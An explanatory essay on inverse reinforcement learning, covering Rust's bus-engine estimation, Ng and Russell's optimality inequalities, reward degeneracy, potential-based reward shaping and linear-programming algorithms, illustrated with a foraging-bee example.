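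Rust's simple formulas depend on strong assumptions. Rawat and Rust point out that other natural distributions, such as the normal, give no simple formula for the probabilities. The shocks must also be independent from month to month, given the mileage. If Zurcher knew about a fault that would last into the next month, the model would be wrong.

### Finding the costs

Rust found the costs by the search described earlier, proposing a reward and adjusting it to fit the recorded behaviour. In his version, the nested fixed-point method, an inner loop solves the Bellman equation for the current guess at the costs, and an outer loop changes the guess to make Zurcher's actual decisions more probable under the softmax rule. On an IBM PC, the inner loop took about a minute and each complete evaluation took about four minutes.

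Assuming that operating costs rise linearly with mileage and that the monthly discount factor is 0.9999, Rust estimated RC at 9.76 and the rise in monthly operating cost at 0.0026 per 5,000-mile band. Both estimates are in units set by the size of the shocks. Since a replacement cost $8,062 on average, one unit is worth about $826. So Zurcher behaved as if every additional 5,000 miles added about $2 to the monthly cost of running a bus.

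Rust also tried a discount factor of 0, under which Zurcher cares only about the current month. The same conversion then gives about $78 per 5,000 miles, because only a steep rise in costs could persuade someone so short-sighted to buy an engine. The far-sighted model fits significantly better (likelihood-ratio statistic 12.8), but the inferred cost changes more than thirtyfold depending on how far ahead Zurcher is assumed to look. Rust's tests also could not reject any of the formulas he tried for the shape of the cost curve. He preferred a straight line and a square-root curve partly because they were simple and agreed with what he knew about buses.

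### An expert who never varies

The abstract of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* specifies "observed, optimal behavior", and the first two algorithms assume the observer knows the entire policy. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, Ng and Russell also dealt with trajectories from an optimal policy. Zurcher's records would not fit these assumptions unless the observer could see everything he saw.

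Assuming a perfectly consistent expert makes the mathematics simpler, but it also throws away information. Rearranging the softmax rule gives

Q(a) − Q(b) = σ log(P(a)/P(b))

If a bee flies to patch B nine times out of ten, we can infer that B is better by 2.2σ, whereas if it always flies there, we can infer only that B is better. Measuring the difference this way depends on the assumption about the shocks, because if wind sometimes blows the bee off course, its mistakes aren't evidence of what it likes.

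O'Briant (2024), in *The Econometrics of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared these two kinds of randomness. She simulated an agent on a grid of 25 cells, with a reward of 1 at the centre, 0.95 on either side and −1 everywhere else. When the agent had normally distributed preference shocks, Rust's method recovered the rewards well. From 100 journeys of ten steps, its average estimates were 0.99, 0.94 and −1.

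O'Briant also tested a method based on Ng and Russell's linear programme, which maximises a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. Her version compares how often the expert and a simulated agent visit each cell, then chooses rewards between −1 and 1 that favour the expert's cells, with a penalty for nonzero rewards. Because the quantity it maximises has no curvature, the best reward for a cell is always −1, 0 or 1. On a grid with true rewards of 1, 0.36, 0.36, 0.33 and −1, it tended to return 1, 0, 0, 0 and −1. This limitation comes from the bounds and penalty in her version, since linear programmes with other constraints can have intermediate solutions.

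In the other simulations, "wind" made the agent move at random 30% of the time, and every method did worse. Rust's method put the cells worth 0.95 at −0.87, although it was at a disadvantage because it still assumed preference shocks. O'Briant traced the problem to the scale of the rewards. With preference shocks, multiplying all the rewards by ten makes an agent more decisive, but with wind it doesn't change the agent's behavior. She concluded that behavior under wind reveals at most the order of the rewards. That conclusion is too strong, because in another of her examples the agent gives up a reward of 50 to avoid the risk of being blown into a cell worth −1,000. That decision depends on the relative sizes of the two rewards, so it reveals more than their order.

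### Predicting people and training machines

Rust wanted to know how many engines a bus company would buy at different prices. As O'Briant explains, engine prices had been stable for so long that Rust could not statistically compare sales at different prices. With an estimate of Zurcher's costs, Rust could change RC in the model and solve the forward problem again.

Economists use structural estimation to predict the effects of new government policies. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. Because the tax had hardly varied, past behaviour offered little evidence of how drivers would respond to a lower one. Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish drivers' preferences about cars and used them to simulate the effects of other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher fuel tax could make most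 people better off, bring in more revenue and reduce emissions. They needed the preferences to work out whether people would be better off, because even a good prediction of car sales would not have shown this.

Machine learning researchers usually use the inferred reward to train an agent or to choose actions for users. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million trips to infer what Google Maps users want from a route. The resulting recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16% to 24%. An engineer can judge such a system by the routes it suggests, even if the reward function doesn't accurately describe what drivers want.

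When the environment changes, both aims depend on having inferred the right preferences. Rawat and Rust describe a self-driving car whose designers infer a reward from city traffic. If that reward mixes up what drivers want with how city traffic moves, the car may drive badly in the country. An economist who inferred the wrong preferences would mispredict the effects of a new tax for the same reason. Economists have sometimes been able to test such predictions. In one study the survey cites, Todd and Wolpin estimated a model from the control group of a field experiment and accurately predicted how the treatment group would behave.

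### Two literatures meet

In their survey, Rawat and Rust date the economic literature to the 1980s and inverse reinforcement learning to more than a decade later, and describe their origins as independent. John Rust wrote the bus study and so has a stake in the matter, but his 1987 footnote supports him on the dates.

The mathematics converged only after 2000. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir used the softmax rule to describe an expert who makes mistakes. Ziebart and colleagues then reached the economists' version by looking for the most random policy that still matches certain totals in the expert's behaviour, such as the distance travelled on each type of road. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021) proved that Ziebart's method and Rust's are equivalent when the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Both adjust the weights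 until the model's totals equal the expert's. But Rust attributes the randomness to information that the observer lacks, whereas in Ziebart's method the agent itself randomises.

Machine learning researchers have acknowledged the debt to control theory. The entry *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* in the Encyclopedia of Machine Learning lists "inverse optimal control" as a synonym. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019), from Russell's own university, credit Kalman with first formulating the problem and Ng and Russell with bringing it to Markov decision processes. The link to economics took longer to be recognized. In 2021, Sanghvi and colleagues presented most of the connections they drew as previously unknown, and in 2024 O'Briant described their work as the only earlier attempt to bridge the two fields. The abstract of the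 2000 paper mentions neither economics nor control theory, but abstracts rarely discuss predecessors, so this is poor evidence of what Ng and Russell knew. Researchers in two fields can also develop separate methods while knowing of each other.

The question was therefore not new at Berkeley, and Rust had already used a Markov decision process to answer it. Besides simple formulas with a few unknown numbers, he had estimated a version with a separate cost for each of the 90 mileage bands. By the early 1990s, economists had also shown that choices alone don't determine the reward. Russell's contribution in 1998 was to pose the problem for learning agents in general. Ng and Russell then set out to describe every reward function that makes a given policy optimal, as Kalman had done for linear systems, and to compute one that a machine could use to learn the expert's skill. Rust had wanted Zurcher's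 costs for a different purpose, to predict how many engines Zurcher would buy.

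## Which rewards make an observed policy optimal?

Ng and Russell's central theorem is that an observed policy is optimal for a reward function exactly when that function satisfies a list of linear inequalities. The theorem applies when there are finitely many states, the reward depends only on the state, and the observer knows the whole policy, the transition probabilities and the discount factor.

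The theorem is easier to write if we rename the actions. In each state, call the action the agent takes a₁. For the bee that goes to patch B and remains there, a₁ means switching at A and staying at B, and a₂ means the opposite. Parr (2024), in *Learning From Observing Behavior*, a set of lecture slides, renumbers the actions in this way too, which is harmless because nothing depends on their names. Let P_a₁ be the table of transition probabilities for an agent that takes a₁ everywhere, and P_a the table for one that takes some other action a everywhere. The observed policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

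(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R is the column of rewards, and "≥ 0" means that no number in the resulting column is negative.

### Deriving the inequalities

The proof needs only the Bellman equations and the matrix formula for the value of a fixed policy.

1. A policy is optimal exactly when no single change of action improves on it. So in every state s, Q(s, a₁) must be at least as large as Q(s, a) for every other action a, with the policy's own values V standing for the future in both.
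2. Q(s, a) is R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′). The reward depends only on the state, so R(s) is the same for both actions and cancels. Dividing by γ leaves Σ P(s′ | s, a₁) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).
3. For all states at once, this is P_a₁V ≥ P_aV, or (P_a₁ − P_a)V ≥ 0.
4. The agent takes a₁ everywhere, so V = (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R. Putting this in place of V gives the theorem.

Each step also holds in reverse, so any reward that satisfies the inequalities makes the policy optimal. The division in step 2 requires γ to be greater than zero. If γ is zero, every policy is optimal, as in the earlier bee example.

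The inverse problem is linear, although the forward problem is nonlinear because it contains a "max". The observer already knows which action the agent takes in each state, so the inverse problem doesn't need the "max". For a known policy, value is a weighted sum of rewards with known weights, and comparing two such sums gives a linear inequality.

### What the inequalities mean for the bee

Each row of the theorem concerns one state and one alternative action. The entries of (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ are discounted counts of future visits to each state. Multiplying by P_a₁ − P_a gives the difference between the visits that follow the usual action and those that follow a single departure from it, after which the agent returns to its policy. If this difference, weighted by the rewards and summed over states, is negative, the agent would have done better to take the alternative action.

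For the bee, with A listed first and γ = 0.9, the matrices are:

```
P_a1 − P_a2 = | −1  1 |   (I − γP_a1)⁻¹ = | 1   9 |   product = | −1  1 |
              | −1  1 |                   | 0  10 |             | −1  1 |
```

A bee that arrives at B on its next move has 10 discounted visits to B ahead of it. A bee that arrives at A has one visit to A and 9 to B. The usual action therefore swaps one visit to A for one visit to B, whichever patch the bee starts from. Both rows give the same condition, −R(A) + R(B) ≥ 0, or

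R(B) ≥ R(A)

This agrees with the earlier calculation for the rewards 0 at A and 1 at B, where the bee lost 0.9 by making a single wrong move. The row gives 1 instead of 0.9 because step 2 divided out γ. The condition would be the same for any γ between 0 and 1, so the observer doesn't need to know how far ahead this bee looks. That is a peculiarity of the example; in Rust's bus study, the inferred costs changed more than thirtyfold with the discount factor.

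Here are four of the rewards that satisfy the condition, along with what each one would mean:

| Reward at A | Reward at B | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | The bee likes something at B |
| −1 | 0 | The bee dislikes something at A |
| 5 | 5 | The bee likes both patches equally |
| 0 | 0 | The bee doesn't care about anything |

If we plot R(A) on the horizontal axis and R(B) on the vertical axis, the possible rewards are all the points on or above the diagonal, so knowing the bee's entire policy rules out half the plane.

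With more states and actions, each inequality still restricts the reward to one side of a flat boundary through zero, and the possible rewards lie where all these half-spaces overlap. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes this region as a convex cone. This means that if two rewards explain the behaviour, so do their sum and any positive multiple of either. With n states and k actions there are n(k − 1) inequalities. For example, twenty states with two actions give 20 inequalities, although there are over a million policies.

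### Degeneracy

Many different rewards can explain the same policy, a problem Ng and Russell call degeneracy. In the abstract of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, they describe it as a key issue for all three of their algorithms. The rewards that explain a policy differ in several ways, some more troubling than others.

**Zero and constant rewards.** If every state has the same reward, whether zero or any other number, all policies have the same value, so any policy is optimal. More generally, adding a number c to the reward in every state adds c/(1 − γ) to the value of every state under every policy, so the differences in value between policies stay the same. With c = −1, the reward (0, 1) becomes (−1, 0). An observer therefore can't tell from the bee's policy whether it is attracted to B or repelled by A.

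This changes if the agent's actions can end the task. *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that crosses a grid of white and shaded cells and stops when it reaches a final cell. The reward has one weight for white cells and one for shaded cells. For the policy in the example, neither weight can be positive, because an agent rewarded for staying on the grid would put off finishing. Adding a constant to the reward of every cell except the last changes how much the agent gains by staying on the grid, so it can change which policy is optimal.

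**Positive rescaling.** Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change which policies are optimal, so rewards of (0, 1) and (0, 100) produce the same ones. Researchers can remove this ambiguity by convention. For example, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) considers only rewards that are non-negative and add up to 1. For the bee's two patches, this leaves the points on the line segment from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1).

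**Rewards that differ in substance.** The two-patch bee is too simple to show this kind of ambiguity. Every reward with R(B) > R(A) is a rescaled and shifted version of (0, 1), so they all rank the bee's policies in the same order. Suppose there is also a patch C, and the bee can fly from any patch to any other. It still goes to B and stays there. The theorem now requires R(B) ≥ R(A) and R(B) ≥ R(C), but places no condition on how A compares with C. In the order (A, B, C), the rewards (0.9, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0.9) both explain the behaviour, but they rank A and C in opposite orders, so neither is a rescaled and shifted version of the other. If frost kills the flowers at B, the first reward sends the bee to A and the second sends it to C.

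### When only constant rewards fit

The theorem can also leave the observer with almost nothing. Take the bee that always switches patches. Now a₁ is "switch" everywhere and a₂ is "stay". The same calculation gives these two rows:

−0.53 R(A) + 0.53 R(B) ≥ 0

0.53 R(A) − 0.53 R(B) ≥ 0

Both can hold only if R(A) = R(B). According to the model, a bee that keeps switching must be indifferent between the patches. An observer who watched a bee go back and forth all day would probably conclude instead that the model has the wrong states, and add the last patch visited to the state.

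Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sort inverse problems geometrically. They treat each row of the theorem as a point in space, so that explaining the policy means finding a flat surface through zero with all the points on it or to one side of it. In the first case, no such surface exists. In the second, every such surface touches at least one point, and in the third, some surface has all the points strictly to one side. The first case can't happen in the setting they describe, with a discount factor below 1, because a constant reward always provides a surface. The always-switching bee belongs to the second case, and no reward makes its policy better than all the others.

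### Why strict inequalities are not enough

One remedy is to require every row to be greater than zero. The observed action is then better than every alternative in every state, so the observed policy is the only optimal one. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives this result for tasks with a fixed number of steps. For the two-patch bee, the stricter condition is R(B) > R(A), which removes (0, 0), (5, 5) and every other pair with equal rewards.

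It removes nothing else. The reward (0, 0.001), under which the bee barely cares where it is, still passes. The rewards (0, 100) and (−1, 0) also pass, as do both of the rewards that differ on A and C in the three-patch example.

No list of strict inequalities of this kind could single out one reward. Suppose a reward satisfies all of them. There are finitely many rows, so the smallest total is above zero, and every row stays positive if we change the reward in each state by a small enough amount. With the reward (0, 1), for example, both rows equal 1, so we can change each patch's reward by anything less than 0.5 in either direction and the bee will still go to B.

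Kalman's steering example in the previous section had a unique answer. If k was 3, then q, the weight on squared error, was also 3. Kalman had fixed the form of the cost and the weight on effort, so q was the only unknown. The steering command could also be any number, so a slightly different q would have made slightly different steering optimal. The bee can only stay or switch, so a slightly different reward usually leaves the same choice optimal.

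Strictness also helps when the observer has to estimate the transition probabilities. Komanduru and Honorio scale the rewards so that their absolute values add up to 1, and assume that some reward scaled this way makes every row at least β, a positive number. If errors in the estimated probabilities change no entry of the rows by more than β/2, the reward their method finds also makes the policy optimal under the true probabilities. The number of observations needed for this guarantee grows in proportion to 1/β², so a policy that is only slightly better than the alternatives requires far more data. The reward found may still differ from the agent's own.

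### Reward shaping

In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell had already studied the same ambiguity as a design problem. They asked how a designer can change a reward function without changing which policies are optimal. The practical motive was reward shaping, in which a designer adds rewards during training so that a program learns faster.

Shaping can go badly wrong. Klassen (2016), in slides that share the paper's title, quotes Randløv and Alstrøm on training a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

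Klassen also gives a simpler example. An agent loses 1 for every step and receives 100 for reaching a goal. The designer adds 3 for each step toward the goal. The agent then gains 2 for a step forward and loses 1 for a step back, so it can go back and forth forever, gaining 1 on each round trip, without reaching the goal. The designer can fix this by also subtracting 3 for each step back, so that the agent loses 2 on a round trip, as it did originally.

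The theorem generalises this fix. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, which Ng and colleagues called its potential. Then, whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its reward. The optimal policies stay the same, whatever numbers the designer chose.

To see why, follow an agent through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, and add up the extra rewards with their discounts:

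[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(s₁), and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so these cancel. The second contributes γ²Φ(s₂) and the third cancels it. This is a telescoping sum, in which everything disappears except the two ends. After T steps the total is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Since γ is less than 1 and there are finitely many potentials, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows. The extra rewards therefore add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. From any given state, every policy's total reward changes by the same amount, so the best policy is still the best and the gaps between policies stay the same.

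### A reward without any nectar

Shaping can produce strange explanations of the bee's behaviour. For example, we can start with the reward (0, 1) and use the bee's optimal values, 9 at A and 10 at B, as the potentials.

| Move | Original reward | Added term | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 | 0 |
| Stay at A | 0 | 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Stay at B | 1 | 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 | 0 |
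| B to A | 1 | 0.9 × 9 − 10 = −1.9 | −0.9 |

Under the new reward, the bee gets zero for the moves it makes and a penalty of 0.9 for any other move. This reward is excellent for training because a learner can see the right move without looking ahead, and Klassen notes that setting the potentials to the optimal values makes learning easy. But it doesn't explain the bee's behavior, since it amounts to claiming that the bee goes to B because it dislikes not going to B.

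Ng and Russell's theorem doesn't cover this reward, because it assumes that rewards depend only on the state. Here, staying at A and leaving A have different rewards, so there is no single number R(A). In general, the shaping term depends on the transition. For the two-patch bee, it depends only on the current state if Φ(A) = Φ(B), in which case it adds a constant. For example, a potential of 10 in both patches adds 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 and turns (0, 1) into (−1, 0). Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts, Russell and colleagues (2023) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that restricting rewards to states usually reduces the freedom to shape them without eliminating it.

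If rewards can depend on the action as well as the state, the full set has a simple description, which *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* credits to work by Metelli and colleagues in 2021. Pick any number V(s) for each state, and any penalty of zero or more for each action the agent does not take. Then set

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − penalty(s, a)

with no penalty for the observed action. Every reward that explains the policy has this form, and every reward of this form explains it. The V terms are a shaping term with the sign of the potential reversed, averaged over the possible next states. So each possible explanation is a shaped version of an empty one like the bee's, in which the agent simply dislikes doing anything else. Values of 9 and 10 with penalties of 0.9 give back the original nectar reward. An observer who has only the policy can't say what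 the V's are, or how large the penalties should be.

### Is shaping the whole of the ambiguity?

The 1999 paper also proved a converse, that without further assumptions about the process, any added term not of this form may make suboptimal policies look best. According to Parr's *Shaping* (2024), for any other added term, there is some Markov decision process in which it changes the optimal policy. Lecture notes titled *Reward Shaping* (2025) add that the proof relies on an assumption about the transition probabilities. They also note that Evan Porteus published a result similar to the shaping theorem in 1975.

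Rewards with the same optimal policy can differ by more than shaping and rescaling. Changing the three-patch bee's reward from (0, 1, 0) to (0.9, 1, 0) is neither a shaping nor a rescaling, but the bee still goes to B. The converse covers only terms that are safe to add to any reward. Adding 0.9 at patch A isn't always safe, because it would change the behaviour of a bee for which B was worth only 0.5. An observer studying one policy in one environment has to consider every reward that gives that policy, including rewards that differ by terms that aren't safe to add in general.

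Skalse and colleagues worked out how much ambiguity about the reward different kinds of expert leave. If the expert always acts optimally, the ambiguity goes well beyond shaping. Shaping is nearly the only ambiguity left if the expert follows the softmax rule, as Zurcher does in Rust's model, and the observer knows how noisy the choices are. The one other ambiguity in that case is that rewards that depend on the next state can vary without changing their average. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits this result to economists as well as machine learning researchers.

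An observer could tell the rewards (0.9, 1, 0) from (0, 1, 0.9) by how often a softmax bee flies to A and to C. If rewards depend only on the patch, the observer could work them out up to a constant.

### Why more watching doesn't help

More observations of the agent in the same environment wouldn't resolve the ambiguity, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the entire policy, which is all that watching a perfectly consistent agent there could reveal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Russell's 1998 abstract with the point that even perfect information about optimal behaviour doesn't determine the reward.

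Under each of the rewards (0, 1), (0, 100) and (−1, 0), the bee is certain to go to B and stay there, so observing this doesn't change the rewards' relative probabilities. An observer who initially thought attraction to B was three times as likely as aversion to A will still think so after ten thousand trips.

More data can help rule out constant rewards, but only with an assumption about how the agent breaks ties. If an indifferent bee tossed a coin at every step, the chance of ten moves in a row matching the policy would be 1 in 1,024, so an observer who saw such a run would soon doubt that the bee was indifferent. But if an indifferent bee might instead settle into a habit, no number of matching moves could rule out indifference. Skalse and colleagues exclude the zero reward by assuming that an optimal agent sometimes takes each of the actions tied for best, though they acknowledge that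 this may be a demanding assumption.

How much the remaining ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. A machine doing the expert's task in the same environment can use any reward that satisfies the strict inequalities, because the expert's policy is the only optimal one under each of them. A biologist who wants to know where the three-patch bee will go after the frost cannot use just any of these rewards, and would learn more from watching the bee in a changed environment. In their 2026 survey, Rawat and Rust still count the problem among the basic challenges that economics and machine learning share. In 2000, Ng and Russell needed an algorithm that returned one reward, so they had to add a rule for choosing among rewards that fit the bee's behaviour equally well.

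## How did Ng and Russell choose one reward when the whole policy is known?

Ng and Russell scored every reward that satisfies the theorem and chose the one with the highest score. A reward scores higher when it makes the observed actions much better than the alternatives, and lower when it is large. In the abstract of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, they call rules of this kind "natural heuristics". The label is fair because the theorem doesn't imply that the agent's own reward would score well.

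Ng and Russell wrote two algorithms for an observer who knows the whole policy. The first handles a finite table of states, and the second handles state spaces too large to list.

### Wide gaps and small rewards

The first algorithm measures, in each state, how much better the observed action a₁ is than the next best action. The theorem already supplies the numbers. Each of its rows compares a₁ with one alternative in one state, so the gap in a state is the smallest of that state's rows. As Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, restate it, the algorithm finds the R that maximises

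Σ min [(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R](s) − λ Σ |R(s)|

where both sums run over the states s, and "min" picks the alternative action a that comes closest to a₁. R must also meet two conditions:

- The observed policy is optimal, so every row of the theorem is at least zero.
- No reward exceeds a chosen limit, R_max, in absolute value.

The number λ sets how heavily large rewards are penalized. (It is unrelated to the λ used for forgetting in the bee model.) The limit on reward size is necessary because doubling every reward doubles every gap, so the score could otherwise grow forever. The exact limit hardly matters because, as Zhu and colleagues note, changing it rescales the answer without changing which states have a nonzero reward.

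In his slides, Parr adds up the gaps between the best action and all the others, instead of using only the gap to the next best. This is simpler to compute, but a large advantage over a bad action can then make up for a small advantage over a good one.

### Removing the minimum and the absolute values

A linear programme can contain only weighted sums, and this score contains a minimum and absolute values. Two standard tricks remove them.

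To handle the minimum, the programme includes a new unknown t(s) for each state, which can be no larger than any of that state's rows. The programme maximises the sum of the t's, so each t(s) ends up equal to the smallest row for its state.

To handle the absolute values, the programme includes an unknown u(s) for each state s, with the constraints u(s) ≥ R(s) and u(s) ≥ −R(s). The score subtracts λ times the sum of the u's, so maximising the score makes each u(s) as small as the constraints allow, which is |R(s)|.

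For the two-patch bee with rewards between −1 and 1, both rows of the theorem are R(B) − R(A), so the complete programme is:

```
maximise    t(A) + t(B) − λ[u(A) + u(B)]

subject to  t(A) ≤ R(B) − R(A)        t(B) ≤ R(B) − R(A)
            R(B) − R(A) ≥ 0
            u(A) ≥ R(A)               u(A) ≥ −R(A)
            u(B) ≥ R(B)               u(B) ≥ −R(B)
            −1 ≤ R(A) ≤ 1             −1 ≤ R(B) ≤ 1
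```

The programme stays small as the problem grows. With n states and k actions, it has 3n unknowns and a number of constraints roughly proportional to n times k.

In a linear programme, every local optimum is also a global one, so a solver can't get stuck at an answer that is only better than its neighbours. Zhu and colleagues revived the algorithm for this reason. Many later methods can get stuck, and neuroscientists who plan experiments around an inferred reward need to be able to reproduce that reward.

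### What the algorithm concludes about the bee

Without the extra unknowns, the bee's score is

2(R(B) − R(A)) − λ(|R(A)| + |R(B)|)

Raising the reward at B from zero to one widens the two gaps by a total of 2 and adds a penalty of λ. Lowering the reward at A from zero by one unit does the same. If λ is below 2, the gain exceeds the penalty, so both rewards move to their limits and the answer is (−1, 1). If λ is above 2, both rewards stay at zero and the answer is (0, 0), while at exactly 2 many rewards tie.

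The true reward was (0, 1), but no value of λ makes it the unique optimum. With λ = 1, for instance, it scores 1, while (−1, 1) scores 2.

This error is harmless for some purposes. The reward (−1, 1) is a rescaled and shifted version of the true one, so a robot bee trained on either would fly to B. But a biologist who wants to know whether the bee is attracted to B or repelled by A would conclude from (−1, 1) that it is both, in equal measure. That conclusion comes from the symmetry of the limits and the penalty rather than from anything about the bee.

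An observer who knows that rewards can't be negative can add this as a constraint, as Zhu and colleagues suggest. For λ below 2, the algorithm then returns (0, 1), which is correct. But it would return the same answer for a bee whose true reward is (−1, 0), because that bee behaves the same way.

### A third patch makes the penalty useful

The penalty on absolute rewards is meant to produce a sparse reward, which is zero in most states. It can't do this with two patches, where A and B have equal and opposite effects on the score, but it can with the three-patch bee from the previous section, which can fly from any patch to any other and always goes to B.

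In each of the three patches, the gap is R(B) minus the larger of R(A) and R(C). Raising R(B) by one unit therefore widens the gaps by a total of 3 and adds λ to the penalty. Lowering both R(A) and R(C) by one unit widens the gaps by the same amount but adds 2λ. So as λ increases, the algorithm stops assigning negative rewards to A and C long before it stops assigning a positive reward to B.

| λ | Two patches (A, B) | Three patches (A, B, C) |
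|---|---|---|
| Below 1.5 | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1, −1) |
| 1.5 to 2 | (−1, 1) | (0, 1, 0) |
| 2 to 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Above 3 | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

With twenty patches, the algorithm would assign reward to B alone for any λ between about 1.05 and 20. When the agent avoids more places, explaining its behaviour by aversion incurs a larger penalty, and it is easier to find a λ that gives a simple answer.

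Zhu and colleagues prove that every problem has a critical λ, above which the chosen reward is zero everywhere. It is 2 for the two-patch bee and 3 for the three-patch bee. They suggest searching for a λ just below the critical value to get the simplest reward that isn't zero everywhere. The critical value depends on the units. The theorem's rows leave out a factor of γ, and restoring it would lower the two-patch bee's critical value from 2 to 1.8.

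They tested the method on a grid of 256 cells, in which every move had a 10% chance of going in a random direction. Solving the programme took 1.65 seconds. The recovered reward had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true one, where 1 means the two are proportional and an unrelated reward would score about 0. The best policy under the recovered reward matched the expert's in 94% of cells. Since the constraints make the expert's policy optimal, the other 6% are probably cells where two actions tie. The algorithm allows ties because it maximises the sum of the gaps, so wide gaps in some cells can offset gaps of zero in others.

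### When there are too many states to list

A helicopter's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so an observer can't make a table with one reward for each state. Ng and Russell's second algorithm assumes instead that the reward is a weighted sum of known features:

R(s) = α₁φ₁(s) + α₂φ₂(s) + … + α_dφ_d(s)

Each φ (phi) is a function the observer chooses in advance, such as height above the ground, and the α's are the unknown weights. This reduces the number of unknowns from infinitely many to d.

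The constraints remain linear. Let V₁ be the value of the observed policy if the reward were φ₁ alone, V₂ its value if the reward were φ₂ alone, and so on. Under a fixed policy, value is a weighted sum of rewards, so the α's carry over directly:

V(s) = α₁V₁(s) + α₂V₂(s) + … + α_dV_d(s)

The observer knows the policy and can estimate each Vᵢ by simulation, before knowing any of the weights.

There are still infinitely many constraints, one for each state and alternative action, so the algorithm checks them only at a finite sample of states. Even then, setting every weight to zero may be the only way to satisfy the sampled constraints, because the true reward may depend on something that isn't among the features.

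Ng and Russell dealt with this by penalising violations instead of forbidding them. Let x be how much better the observed action is than the best alternative. According to Mario Martin's lecture slides, each state adds x to the score if x is positive and 2x if it is negative. This rule also fits into a linear programme, because it is the smaller of x and 2x. Parr's slides add a limit on the size of the weights, which has the same purpose as R_max.

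Suppose five patches lie in a row, numbered 0 to 4 by their distance from the hive, and the bee can move one patch at a time. It flies to patch 3 and remains there. The observer has only one feature, the distance, so R(s) = αs, with α between −1 and 1. If violations were forbidden, α would have to be zero. The bee's flights from patches 0, 1 and 2 require more distance to be better, and its refusal to remain at patch 4 requires the opposite. With penalties, α = 1 and γ = 0.9, the score is as follows:

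| Patch | Observed move | Next best move | Gap | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fly to 1 | Stay | 2.71 | 2.71 |
| 1 | Fly to 2 | Stay | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 2 | Fly to 3 | Stay | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Stay | Fly to 4 | −1 | −2 |
| 4 | Fly to 3 | Stay | −1 | −2 |

The total is 1.61, which is higher than the score of zero for α = 0, so the algorithm infers that the bee likes distance. That is reasonable, since it fits three of the five patches. But the result depends on the factor of 2, which has no particular justification. If violations counted threefold, the total would be −0.39 and the algorithm would return α = 0. The result also depends on which patches are sampled, and an observer who checked only patches 3 and 4 would also get α = 0.

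A better remedy is for the observer to add the square of the distance as a feature. A reward such as s − s²/6 then peaks at patch 3 and explains every move. The algorithm can't generate this feature, so explaining the bee's behavior depends largely on whoever writes the list of features.

### Why should good actions be much better than bad ones?

According to The Gradient, the intuition behind the first heuristic is that a useful reward should clearly distinguish the observed policy from others. This makes sense if a machine will learn from the reward, because a wide gap between the observed policy and the others helps protect the machine against errors in the transition probabilities and against stopping its training too early.

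The heuristic is much weaker as a claim about the agent, because a consistent bee behaves the same way whether the gap is narrow or wide. There is also some reason to expect narrow gaps in nature, since a forager that drains the richest flowers first will soon be choosing between patches that are almost equally good.

The algorithm can penalise the true reward heavily in such cases. Suppose the three-patch bee's true reward is (0.9, 1, 0), so that it likes A almost as much as B. With λ = 2, this reward scores 3 × 0.1 − 2 × 1.9 = −3.5, while (0, 0, 0), under which the bee wants nothing, scores 0. The algorithm returns (0, 1, 0). If frost then kills the flowers at B, an observer who trusts this answer will expect the bee to be indifferent between A and C.

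### Why should most rewards be zero?

*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) gives a better argument for sparsity, which is that in many real decision problems most states have negligible rewards. A chess player is rewarded at the end of the game, and a traveller on arrival. A sparse reward is also easier to read and check.

But a bee burns energy every second it flies, so a realistic reward for a bee might be slightly negative almost everywhere. The penalty also depends on where zero is, which we can't infer from the bee's behaviour. Subtracting 0.1 from every patch changes none of the bee's choices, yet it turns the sparse reward (0, 1, 0) into (−0.1, 0.9, −0.1), which has no zeros. Whether a reward is sparse also depends on how the modeller defines the states, since dividing patch B into fifty separate flowers would turn one nonzero reward into fifty.

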